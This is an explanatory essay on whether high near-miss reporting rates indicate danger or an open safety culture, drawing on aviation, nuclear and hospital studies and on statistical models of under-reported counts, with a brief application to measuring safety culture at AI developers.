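# Whether High Near-Miss Reporting Rates Signal Good Safety Culture or High Hazard

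## What a near-miss report is and the two ways to read a high count

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, hospitals, railways, and chemical and nuclear plants ask their staff to report such events so that managers can learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. Boards, regulators and occasionally the press then have to interpret a high number of reports without having seen the events. A workplace may file many reports because it is dangerous, or because its staff are unusually willing to report near misses. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about its safety culture, the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation treats safety in practice.

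### Near misses, precursors and accidents

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of an American project on the warning signs of accidents, gives one example from hospitals and another from aviation. In the hospital example, a doctor orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, and the ordering software alerts the doctor in time to change the order.

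In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach instructions and narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles Airport, outside Washington. After landing, they reported the incident to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots. The airlines had no established way to share such warnings, so the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake in poor visibility and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board.

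The TWA crash was an accident, an event that causes harm. The United flight was a precursor to it. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a path to a serious accident. A near miss is one kind, and a broken backup generator is another, even if nobody needs it at the time. Some people also count shifts in an organisation's culture as precursors. The National Academy of Engineering asked its workshop participants not to do this, so that they could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without treating the organisation itself as one.

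Even a single near miss is hard to interpret. The academy's committee calls precursors "inherently ambiguous" because something going wrong is evidence of risk, but the fact that no accident followed is evidence of safety. Foam had come off and struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 space shuttle missions for which NASA's engineers had photographs. The shuttle returned each time, and over the years engineers and managers came to regard the strikes as an acceptable risk. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle.

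### From an event to a rate

A near-miss report is one person's account of such an event. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, describe the form that staff of England's National Health Service (NHS) fill in. It has menus for the type of incident, place, time and degree of harm, and a box for what happened and what anyone did about it. The reporter judges the degree of harm. Staff use the same form when a patient is harmed, so the English figures mix near misses with accidents, though 70.3% of the reports acute hospitals filed over a decade concerned incidents without harm.

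The report count is the number of events an organisation records in a period. A big hospital will have a higher count than a small one even if the two are equally safe and their staff are equally willing to report. Analysts therefore divide the count by exposure, the amount of activity in which events could occur, to get the report rate. Airlines can measure exposure in flights, and hospitals in admissions. If two hospitals each have 1,000 reports, but the first admitted 20,000 patients and the second 10,000, their rates are 5 and 10 reports per 100 admissions. The rate adjusts for size but not for differences in willingness to report.

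### Why industries with rare disasters collect near misses

Accidents are the natural thing to count, but there are too few of them. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) points out that the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at about one per million departures for 25 years, and that at such a low rate, a change from one year to the next is more likely to be noise than a sign of how safe the system is.

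At that rate, an airline with 100,000 departures a year has about a 90% chance of a year without a fatal accident. An airline of the same size that is twice as dangerous has about an 82% chance. Both will usually have a clean record for the year, so a regulator who looks only at accidents will need a very long time to tell them apart.

Near misses are far more common than accidents and often easier to study. The National Academy of Engineering notes that after an accident, the damage may be too severe for investigators to reconstruct what happened, witnesses may be unavailable, and the people involved may keep quiet for fear of liability. After a near miss, the system is usually intact and its operators can explain what they did. In the industries that adopted near-miss reporting (aviation, aerospace, nuclear power, and chemicals), accidents can be terrible but are too rare to learn much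 from.

A single report can reveal a failure that nobody had imagined, and sharing it can keep people wary in a company that has never had a disaster. The number of reports hardly matters for these purposes. But the academy's committee also lists tracking precursors over time, as evidence that a system is becoming safer or more dangerous, and that depends on the number of reports.

That purpose depends on a link between small events and large ones. The best-known proposed link is a ratio published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, who worked on industrial safety for an insurance company. Harvey and Cregan (2023), in *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries*, restate it as the iceberg model, with 29 less serious incidents and 300 near misses for every serious incident. If the ratio were fixed, a site with 600 near misses would have about two serious incidents, and a manager who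 halved the near misses would also halve the serious incidents.

The claim about halving assumes that minor and major events share their causes, which the ratio alone does not show. Sometimes they clearly do, as when the United and TWA crews made much the same mistake over the same mountain. But getting refinery workers to hold the handrail reduces falls on the stairs without changing the chance that a pressure vessel will burst.

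Reason's account of accidents supports the same doubt. He separates individual accidents, where a person is often both the agent and the victim and little protects them from the hazard, from organisational accidents, where several layers of defence have to fail together. A count dominated by trips and cuts may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of explosions. Heinrich's idea is most plausible for near misses that are recognisably part of the sequence of events leading to the disaster in question.

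### Many reports as a sign of danger

The simplest way to read a high count is as a sign of danger. Near misses are bad events, so more of them is worse, and if Heinrich was right, they also predict accidents.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reads its precursor count as a measure of hazard. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how the agency's analysts screened out 141 of the 165 event reports that plant operators issued in 2024 and analysed the other 24. Nine met the programme's threshold for a precursor, which for degraded equipment is an added probability of core damage of at least one in a million. An inspection finding supplied a tenth precursor. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. No group of precursors showed a statistically significant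 increase, and Hunter concludes from this that the operators' risk management and the agency's oversight are effective.

The inference is reasonable there, mainly because the count depends little on people's willingness to report. Federal rules require operators to report, and the agency's analysts, rather than the people involved, decide which events are precursors. The tenth precursor of 2024, a diesel generator that failed during a test at the Waterford plant, was listed even though the operator had not issued an event report. The count is still a crude measure of risk, because two of the 74 precursors, both losses of off-site power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

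Hospital regulators have looked at reports with a similar hope, and with much less compulsion behind the figures. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, was already assessing their incident reporting rates when Howell and colleagues wrote. They call it a reasonable expectation that so many reports should permit valid judgments about the risk to patients in one hospital compared with another, and they recall that a major inquiry into failings at an English hospital was incredulous that nobody did this routinely. (They themselves advise against it, having compared the rates with other hospital data.)

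A hospital board has similar reasons on a smaller scale. It cannot watch the wards, but it can quickly compare its hospital's rate with those of similar hospitals as a measure of safety. The National Patient Safety Agency, which collected the reports, designed its summaries for boards to make this comparison, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *Incident reporting improves*. However, the agency wanted boards to draw the opposite conclusion from a high rate.

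### Many reports as a sign of openness

On the openness reading, a high count shows that people notice trouble and are not afraid to mention it. The theory comes from Reason, who argues that a safe culture is, for practical purposes, an informed one, whose members know the hazards they face and how their defences can fail. Where accidents are scarce, that knowledge has to come from incidents and near misses. Staff hold much of it, and much of it concerns their own slips and lapses. The organisation therefore needs a reporting culture, the part of safety culture that concerns people's willingness to report errors and near misses.

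That willingness depends partly on how the reporting system is designed. Reason draws on O'Leary and Chappell, who built two successful aviation reporting systems and recommend keeping reporters' names confidential, separating the people who collect reports from those who hand out discipline, sending back useful feedback quickly, and making the form easy. In his view, trust matters most, and it depends on how the organisation handles blame.

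Reason disagrees with those who want a "no blame" culture. A blanket amnesty would also protect the reckless, and colleagues who know which people are reckless would lose faith in management. He wants a just culture instead, which *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes as a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts.

To show how hard the line is to draw, Reason describes three technicians who each miss a crack while inspecting an aircraft's fuselage at night. The first used the work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second walked underneath with a torch to save effort. The third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights, the shift was short-handed and the aircraft was about to leave. Reason considers the second technician culpable and the third a victim of circumstances for which the company is responsible.

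The case also shows why culture affects the count. The missed crack is the same event on all three nights. If the technician is the one who later realises the mistake, whether he reports it depends on what he expects to happen to him. Under a manager who punishes every broken rule, the man with the broken stand has good reason to say nothing, and the company would then lose a report from which it could have learned about the stand.

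Soviet nuclear power is the extreme case of underreporting. Reason quotes the engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people did not notify each other about accidents at nuclear power stations, so that it was "as if no accidents had taken place at all". Anyone who judged the industry by the accidents it acknowledged would have thought it very safe until Chernobyl.

Willingness to report is therefore a necessary part of a safe culture, but a high number of reports doesn't show that an organisation has a safe culture. Reason himself says the crucial cultural difference is what an organisation does about the weaknesses it already knows of, and a company can collect reports diligently without fixing any of the problems they describe.

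The National Patient Safety Agency made a stronger claim than Reason's argument supports. In its March 2010 *Organisation Patient Safety Incident Report*, a feedback sheet for individual NHS organisations, the agency charted hospitals ranked by reports per 100 admissions, under a heading about whether they were actively encouraging staff to report. Below the chart it wrote, "Organisations that report more incidents usually have a better and more effective safety culture."

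The agency reasoned that nobody can learn and improve without knowing what the problems are. That is a good reason to report, but it isn't evidence for the word "usually", which is a claim about how hospitals actually differ. The agency was more careful on the next page, where it told hospitals that an unusual profile of reports might reflect their reporting culture, services or patients, but "could also be pointing you to high risk areas".

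When the agency first released figures for each NHS organisation, the trade magazine HSJ remarked that this league table made it harder than usual to tell good performers from bad. High reporters might be careless, and low reporters might be hiding the truth. According to HSJ, the agency believed that the numbers had to go up before they could come down. On that view, a high count is good news for now and a low one is the eventual aim. HSJ also reported that Leicester City primary care trust, which employed two people to persuade clinicians to report, had a figure almost nine times the average for its peers. That figure doesn't show that care in Leicester was nine times as dangerous, or that it was safe.

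The openness reading has had critics inside the NHS too. *Put safety first* (2015), a set of slides for health service staff from the Sign up to Safety campaign, states that "Increased reporting does not mean a better safety culture". It argues that repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest that people are good at reporting but their organisation is bad at learning.

The campaign preferred to judge reporting culture by what staff report. It took reports mostly about equipment, processes or other people's errors as a sign of a weak culture, since such reports have few consequences for the reporter. It took people reporting their own mistakes as a sign of a good culture, and people reporting their own rule-breaking as a sign of an outstanding one. The slides contain no data to support this scale, but it fits Reason's account of what people fear.

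### Why the question matters for AI developers

Measuring safety culture at companies that build AI systems raises the same difficulty. A survey score, interview rating or behavioural indicator needs to be validated, which means testing whether it tracks what it claims to measure by comparing it with something that should be related to it. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as that comparison, just as they are too rare for a regulator to tell two airlines apart, and there are only a few leading developers to compare. Recorded incidents are much more common, so it is tempting to use them instead.

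Suppose the developer with the best survey score also records the most incidents per hour of AI agent operation. The survey has failed its test if a high count indicates danger, but passed if it indicates openness about reporting incidents.

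## Why a count alone cannot separate danger from openness

Whether that survey has passed or failed depends on what produced the developer's high count. An event enters the records only if it happens, someone notices it, someone reports it, and someone classifies it as the kind of event the organisation counts. On average, then:

report count = exposure × hazard rate × probability of noticing × probability of reporting × probability of classifying as countable

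The hazard rate is the number of events that really occur per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. Each probability applies only to events that got through the step before it, so the probability of reporting is the share of noticed events that people report. The three probabilities multiply to the reporting fraction, the share of real events that enter the count. Dividing by exposure leaves a shorter formula:

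report rate = hazard rate × reporting fraction

On the danger reading, report rates differ because hazard rates differ. On the openness reading, they differ because reporting fractions do.

### What moves each factor

Exposure grows with the amount of work, but it isn't always obvious what to measure. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, a study of a new tool for emergency doctors, divided reports by patient visits but conceded that it had no true denominator. A resuscitation offers more chances for error than treating a sprained ankle, so a department that starts to see sicker patients will appear to have a higher hazard rate per visit.

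The hazard rate depends partly on equipment, staffing and workload. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese infectious disease hospital about needle injuries and splashes of body fluid over the previous year. Among nurses who had at least one such exposure, 57% described their usual workload as heavy or very heavy, compared with 30% of the others.

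Noticing an incident depends on skill, attention and instruments, and its effect on reporting is easy to confuse with the effects of other factors. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities* found that experienced staff in the surgical departments it covered were more likely to have reported an incident in the past year. They may be better at recognising incidents, more confident about reporting them, or present at more of them, but the study did not test which.

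According to *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, people who notice an event may not report it because they lack time, feel that nothing will improve or fear exposing a user's error. The paper adds that staff usually don't report a problem they can fix. This lowers near-miss counts in particular, since many near misses are problems that somebody fixed in time. In Tang and colleagues' survey, nurses with little or no knowledge of the reporting procedure were 56% more likely to have left at least one event unreported, after adjustment for other differences.

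Severity also affects reporting. Hauer (2006), in *The frequency-severity indeterminacy*, points out that people are more likely to report a severe road crash than a mild one, so a rise in reported crashes could mean more crashes or worse ones. He argues that researchers have mistakenly attributed older drivers' large share of reported crashes to how often they crash. Regulators' figures can also omit injuries that workers did report, because, as Washington State University's *accident under reporting and safety climate* notes, an employer can fail to pass them on.

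Classification depends on rules and on the people who apply them. In August 2011, controllers at Charlotte's airport cleared 157 take-offs and landings on a runway while a disabled airliner protruded into its protected area. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first recorded these as runway incursions, then changed them to non-events because senior officials judged that safety had not suffered. Reclassification means recording a real event under a milder category, or as no event, so that it leaves the count. In this case it kept the year's national total of controller errors almost level instead of rising by about 9%.

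### Two teams with the same count

Suppose that two teams do the same amount of work, and that every report they file is countable. The numbers here are invented.

| | Team A | Team B | Team B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses in a month | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of noticed events reported | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Reporting fraction | 60% | 15% | 30% |
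| Reports | 60 | 60 | 90 |

At first both teams file 60 reports, although B has four times as many near misses. Then the danger in B falls by a quarter and its people become twice as willing to report what they notice, so its reports rise by half.

After the change, a manager who treats reports as a sign of danger will be right that B is more dangerous than A but wrong that B is getting worse. If the manager instead treats them as a sign of openness, they will be right that B has become more open but wrong that it is more open than A.

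The FAA's count of errors in which controllers let aircraft get too close rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The agency attributed the rise mainly to better reporting, through a non-punitive programme for controllers and software that detected such errors near airports. The Inspector General's auditors disagreed in part. The centres that handle high-altitude traffic had had automatic detection for years, and their errors still rose by 39%, from 353 to 489. Another 147 of the extra errors came from a type of landing in Southern California that a waiver had allowed until the FAA's safety oversight office revoked it.

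Subtracting the high-altitude centres' 136 extra errors and the 147 landings from the total increase of 653 leaves 370. If nothing had become more dangerous at the other facilities, better noticing and reporting would have to explain all 370. But if real errors there had also risen by 39%, that rise would explain about 340 of them. The national totals are compatible with both explanations. The 39% itself may not reflect hazard alone, since the auditors also mention better replay tools and stricter recording of missed readback errors, which could have raised the count at the high-altitude centres too.

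The argument resumed two years later. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* gives the count as 1,895 in fiscal year 2011 and 4,394 in fiscal year 2012. Aviation Today (2013) reported that the FAA attributed the jump to a new system that recorded violations automatically, whereas before it had relied on controllers and pilots to report them. The Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office were not fully convinced.

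### Good culture pushes the count both ways

A good safety culture should prevent some near misses, which lowers the count, and lead people to report more of the rest, which raises it.

Tang and colleagues' survey is consistent with both effects. They asked nurses about safety climate, meaning how seriously staff think their workplace takes safety. Nurses who had had no needle injuries or splashes rated it slightly higher (3.4 out of 5) than nurses who had (3.2). Among the nurses who had had an injury or splash, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a 23% lower chance of having left an event unreported. But the nurses answered everything in a single questionnaire, so an injury may have lowered a nurse's opinion of the hospital rather than the reverse.

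Safety climate can have a large effect on reporting. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites Probst and colleagues, who found that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in those with a positive one. Since this means that 19% and 53% of injuries were reported, an organisation with a poor climate would need about 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a positive climate to produce the same count.

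When hazard falls and reporting improves, the count rises only if the reporting fraction grows by a larger factor than the hazard shrinks. Team B's hazard fell to three quarters of its old level, so its count would rise if its reporting fraction grew by more than a third, and the fraction doubled. Team A could not have doubled its reporting fraction, because it already records 60% of its near misses. If it halved its hazard to 50 a month, even perfect reporting would give a count of 50, below the present 60.

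This gives some support to the National Patient Safety Agency's belief that the number of reports had to rise before it could fall. An organisation that hides most of its near misses can report many more, while one that reports nearly all of them can lower its count only by becoming safer. But a falling count might also mean that people have stopped reporting.

A rising count needs the same caution. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments*, a review of ways to protect tired nurses, sensibly warns that a better safety climate may at first increase reports, and that managers might then abandon a programme that works. But the review also tells institutions to interpret such an increase as improved detection and reporting rather than worsening safety. The increase alone can't justify that interpretation. The review's other suggestion, to track independent safety indicators as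 well, is better.

### When the report rate tracks hazard and when it tracks openness

The same reasoning applies to comparisons across many workplaces. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log report rate = log hazard rate + log reporting fraction

Let *h* be the standard deviation of the log hazard rate across workplaces, *f* the standard deviation of the log reporting fraction, and *c* the covariance between the two logs, which is their correlation times *h* times *f*. Then:

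correlation of log report rate with log hazard rate = (*h*² + *c*) / (*h* × √(*h*² + *f*² + 2*c*))

Swapping *h* and *f* gives the correlation with the log reporting fraction.

Suppose *h* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.8. A workplace one standard deviation above average in hazard has about 1.5 times the typical hazard rate, and a workplace one standard deviation above average in reporting has about 2.2 times the typical reporting fraction. Suppose also that the two have a correlation of −0.5, so dangerous workplaces tend to report less. This is plausible because some conditions affect both. In Tang and colleagues' survey, nurses who worked many night shifts were over-represented among those with injuries or splashes and were less likely to report them.

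With these numbers *c* is −0.16 and *h*² is 0.16, so the top of the fraction is zero. The report rate has no correlation with hazard, and its correlation with the reporting fraction is about 0.87, so in this set of workplaces it is a good measure of openness but not of danger. Doubling the hazard in any one workplace would still double its reports if the reporting fraction stayed the same. The correlation with hazard is zero because more dangerous workplaces conceal just enough of their near misses to cancel the difference.

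These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the report rate has a correlation of 0.87 with hazard and none with openness. With the original standard deviations but a correlation of −0.8 between hazard and reporting fraction, the report rate has a correlation of about −0.45 with hazard, so workplaces with more reports tend to be safer. A finding from one industry therefore may not hold in another where hazard and reporting vary differently. A null result, such as the one Howell and colleagues obtained for report rates and deaths in English hospitals, also does not show that hazard has no effect on reports.

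Nobody can calculate *h* or *f* from report rates alone, but there is evidence that reporting fractions can vary widely. *Incomplete Accident Reporting*, a meta-analysis of road accident studies, found that official statistics captured between 21% and 88% of hospital-treated injuries, depending on the country.

### Why more reports of the same kind do not help

In the standard statistical model, we cannot tell Team A from the original Team B by watching them for longer, even if we compare how much their counts vary from month to month.

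If near misses occur independently at a steady average rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, whose shape depends only on its mean. Suppose each near miss also has the same chance of being recorded, independently of the others, a process statisticians call random thinning.

Suppose a month is divided into a million instants. In each, Team A has a 100-in-a-million chance of a near miss and a 60% chance of recording it, while Team B has a 400-in-a-million chance of a near miss and a 15% chance of recording it. Both teams therefore have a 60-in-a-million chance of a report in each instant, and their monthly counts follow the same Poisson distribution, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about eight. Ten more years of counts would allow a more precise estimate of that mean, but they couldn't be used to tell whether a team averages 100 near misses a month or 400.

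Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) give the general result in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, a study of tuberculosis in Brazil. If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution and each event is reported independently with the same probability, the reported count is also Poisson, with a mean equal to the true mean times the reporting probability. Every pair of values with the same product therefore fits the records equally well, which makes this an identification problem.

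Real event counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows, for example because events cluster in bad weeks. The usual remedy is a negative binomial distribution, which has a parameter for the extra spread. Stoner and colleagues note that thinning leaves that parameter unchanged, so the spread can't be used to work out the reporting fraction either.

Other assumptions would make the variation informative. If Team A had exactly 100 near misses every month and Team B exactly 400, Team A's monthly reports would vary by about five and Team B's by about seven, and a long enough record would distinguish the teams. But an analyst would have to know that the real numbers were constant, and nobody has observed them.

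Adding explanatory variables, such as staffing or shift patterns, may not separate hazard from reporting. In *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data*, Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2012) describe this problem in a common type of model, which multiplies an exponential function (here, for hazard) by a logistic one (for the chance of reporting). Replacing the reporting fraction with its complement and multiplying the hazard by the original odds of reporting gives the same predicted count. Team B's 60 reports could therefore come from 400 near misses reported at 15% or about 71 reported at 85%.

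The swap can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an analyst fits a model in which night shifts can affect both hazard and reporting, and estimates that they raise hazard a little and reduce reporting a lot. A mirror-image model, in which night shifts lower hazard and increase reporting, fits the records exactly as well. To choose between them, the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as a variable known to affect reporting but not hazard.

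Patterns over time are more promising when events cause one another, as infections do. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) shows with simulated counts that the link between one period's cases and the next looks weaker as underreporting gets worse. In principle, an analyst could estimate the reporting probability from the weakened link. But *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) proves that, in a standard model of this kind, constant underreporting is indistinguishable from cases whose influence fades gradually over several periods. The estimate therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about how events influence later ones, and many near misses have no such influence.

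### The missing fact

Knowing the real number of near misses in a defined sample of the work would settle the matter. Suppose an observer watches a random tenth of Team B's shifts in the first month and sees 40 near misses, of which six appear in the team's reports. The reporting fraction is then about 15%, and the team's 60 reports imply about 400 near misses. This method requires independent detection, meaning that the observer finds events without relying on anyone choosing to report them. *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data* (Dvorzak and Wagner, 2016) uses validation data for this purpose.

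Estimating a trend in hazard requires less information. If Team B's managers know that reports rose 50% while the reporting fraction doubled, they can divide 1.5 by 2 and conclude that hazard has fallen to three quarters of its old level, without knowing the fraction before or after. Likewise, comparing two teams' hazards from their report counts requires only the ratio of their reporting fractions.

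Repeated reports of the same event can also show how readily people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied New Yorkers' reports of problems with street trees. They prove that, without duplicate reports, nobody can separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. With duplicates, the first report establishes that a problem exists, and the speed of later reports shows how readily people report it. With this method, they found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of Queens residents, after allowing for the type of problem.

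Similarly, ecologists who estimate animal numbers from imperfect counts must survey at least some sites more than once, according to *spAbundance* (2023), a description of software for this purpose. But a near miss may last two seconds and have only one witness, unlike a fallen tree, which stays put until somebody removes it. Duplicate reports will therefore help mainly with events that several people see or that leave a trace.

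When nobody can observe the events directly, analysts can use an outside estimate of the reporting fraction instead. Stoner and colleagues had no complete tuberculosis counts for Brazil's small regions, so they built their model around an informed assumption about the average reporting rate, and their result depends on that assumption. Hauer and Hakkert show in *Extent and some implications of incomplete accident reporting* that the precision of a safety estimate depends on both the share of accidents reported and how accurately analysts know that share. If Team B's managers knew only that its original reporting fraction was between 10% and 20%, the team's 60 reports could represent anywhere from 300 to 600 near misses.

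## Evidence that open workplaces file more reports

Most of the evidence that open workplaces file more reports comes from studies that compare recorded events with staff opinions of their workplace but have no measure of how many events actually happened. The best known is Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but they had more recorded errors.

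### Eight nursing units

Edmondson was interested in how groups catch mistakes. Her paper opens with a heart surgery patient whose drip held lidocaine, which steadies the heart's rhythm, instead of heparin, which prevents clots. By the time an evening nurse noticed the mix-up, at least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription. Edmondson argues that failing to notice an error is as critical as making it.

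Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained medical investigators working independently of her study looked for drug errors in each unit. They read patients' charts and visited informally every day, and collected confidential written reports. Edmondson added the errors that had harmed a patient to those that could have, and divided the total by patient days. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days.

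She measured each unit's climate with a survey based on one for airline cockpit crews. It went to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey answers, observed and interviewed staff in all eight units, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

Staff in units with higher error rates rated their nurse managers higher on coaching (a rank correlation of 0.74) and setting direction (0.74). They also gave higher ratings to their unit's performance (0.76) and working relationships (0.74). The second researcher's ranking of the units by openness matched the error rates closely, except for one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient felt that her manager had put her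 "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. Combining these two factors is much like multiplying a hazard rate by the fraction of events that people report.

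She supported the inference by separating errors known only from voluntary reports from errors that chart reviewers had also found.

| | Correlation with coaching | Correlation with direction setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors known only from voluntary reports | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Errors also found by chart review | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Staff can avoid mentioning an error more easily than they can keep it out of the chart. The correlations in the second row were not statistically significant, though both rows should show a strong correlation if well-led units simply made more errors. Edmondson also found no relationship between the unit scores she tested and drug reactions that involved no human error. The open units would probably have had more of these reactions too if they had merely had sicker patients on more drugs.

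### How much eight units can show

Edmondson's study compared only eight units. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the main results only just pass. A rough 95% interval around 0.74 runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could well be due to chance.

The survey questions closest to her explanation also gave weaker results than the questions about leadership. Error rates correlated at 0.55 with a score for willingness to report and at 0.44 with disagreement that mistakes are "held against you", but neither correlation was statistically significant.

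Good teams may also notice more errors. Units with higher detected error rates also intercepted more errors before they reached a patient, and a nurse who catches a colleague's mistake both prevents an injury and gives the investigators an error to count. This would mean the well-led units were better at finding errors, whether or not they were more willing to admit them. Alternatively, a high error rate may have come first and led the nurse manager to do more coaching.

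Differences in detection also seem unlikely to explain the whole range of error rates, and the units' real error rates probably differed as well. If all eight units made errors at the same rate, and the unit with 23.7 per 1,000 patient days detected every one, then the unit with 2.3 detected fewer than one in ten, even with investigators reading its charts every day.

Edmondson writes that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors", and she treats the idea that open units make fewer errors as speculation. She claims that willingness to report varies with how open staff think their leaders are, so the teams that most need to improve may be the least likely to reveal their errors. According to one online summary, Edmondson "Established that error reporting is a measure of safety culture, not error frequency", but her data could not establish that.

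She has since argued that openness reduces errors in the long run, because colleagues can avoid a mistake they have heard about. When AAMCNews asked her whether freedom to report leads to fewer errors, she answered, "Ultimately yes, but not all by itself." Her view is plausible, but six months of data from eight units aren't enough to test it.

### Larger studies that took fewer reports as a good sign

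Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, studied almost ten times as many units and reached the opposite interpretation. They surveyed 1,033 nurses and 78 nurse managers in 78 units of ten American Catholic hospitals, then counted the medication errors that each unit's staff reported to the hospital's incident system over the next six months. Staff reported an average of 12 errors per unit.

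The study's main measure was a nine-question scale of safety organising, which covers behaviour such as discussing errors and questioning the usual way of working. Nurses reported whether their manager was fair and acted with integrity, and managers reported whether most patients were on care pathways (standard treatment plans). The analysis adjusted for the number of beds, type of unit, staffing, and nurses' experience and education.

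Units that scored higher on safety organising had fewer reported errors. The coefficient implies about 11% fewer for a unit one standard deviation above average, other things being equal. Units with more trust in their manager had more reported errors, about 16% more for each standard deviation. But among units high on safety organising, those with high trust had about one fewer reported error than those with less trust, and those that used care pathways extensively had about three fewer than those that used them less.

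Vogus and Sutcliffe interpret fewer reports as safer care. They say that most studies have found fewer reports where safety culture is good, although they acknowledge that it is "intuitively appealing" to expect more. They also argue that if many reports indicated a good unit, reports should rise and fall with other signs of safety. Instead, earlier research had linked a good safety climate to fewer back injuries among nurses, and safety organising to fewer patient falls. In their own data, nurse managers rated quality of care lower in units with more reported errors.

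The managers' ratings are weak evidence, since a manager who has read many incident reports may rate the unit lower because of them. The falls and back injuries are better evidence that good units have a lower hazard rate, but they don't show what share of errors their staff report. If a good unit makes half as many errors as a poor one and its staff report a share 1.5 times as large, it will file 25% fewer reports. That unit would be safer, as Vogus and Sutcliffe argue, and its staff would be more willing to report, as Edmondson argues.

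The results for trust fit Edmondson's account. Trust in a manager should mainly affect whether nurses admit to errors, while safety organising includes checks that prevent them. That would explain why trust alone was associated with more reports and safety organising with fewer, although the interaction between them complicates this explanation. Vogus and Sutcliffe also cite earlier work in which incident systems captured only 5% to 15% of medication errors. With so many errors missing, a modest difference in reporting could hide a large difference in safety or suggest one that doesn't exist. They recommend checking their findings by direct observation.

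The two studies interpreted error counts in opposite ways partly because they had different data. Edmondson could compare the errors that investigators found in charts with those that staff volunteered. Vogus and Sutcliffe had only the incident system, so they looked for support in other outcomes. Both studies also started from the view that well-led units are safer, and neither result could easily have counted against it. Someone who holds that view can attribute more recorded errors in well-led units to better detection and fewer to better prevention. Testing the view would require counting errors in a way that doesn't depend on the staff.

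Hofmann and Mark (2006) found in a random national sample of American hospitals that safety climate predicted medication errors, nurses' back injuries and patients' urinary tract infections. Like Edmondson, they included open and constructive responses to errors in their idea of a good climate, yet they found that a better climate went with fewer errors. They counted only medication errors that had done some harm, which are harder for staff to hide than near misses, so differences in willingness to report probably affected the count less.

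Chang and Mark (2011), in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, studied a still larger sample of 279 nursing units in 146 randomly selected hospitals. They asked whether a unit's learning climate, the part of its safety culture that concerns learning from errors, changes how strongly its medication errors depend on conditions such as its mix of nurses. An American health agency's summary of the study describes the relationship between staffing, culture and errors as complex. The sample is large enough to largely deal with the problem of chance, since a correlation of about 0.12 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. However, a low number of recorded errors could still mean either that few errors occurred or that few were reported.

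A later study of 28 units, *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction*, found mixed results. The units recorded between 0 and 75 medication errors in a year. They recorded more where nurse managers spent more time planning and evaluating activities such as process improvements, and fewer where patients were more satisfied with the outcome of their care. The managers' reviews may have uncovered more errors, or managers may have spent more time on reviews because their units had more errors.

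### Two surveys from 2026

Recent surveys have asked individual staff how many events they reported and what they think of their hospital's safety culture. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* (Barnawi and Mohd Said, 2026) surveyed 400 dialysis nurses at four Saudi hospitals. Nurses who had reported 21 or more events in the past year rated the culture worst. Compared with them, nurses who had reported none had 4.6 times the odds of giving a better rating.

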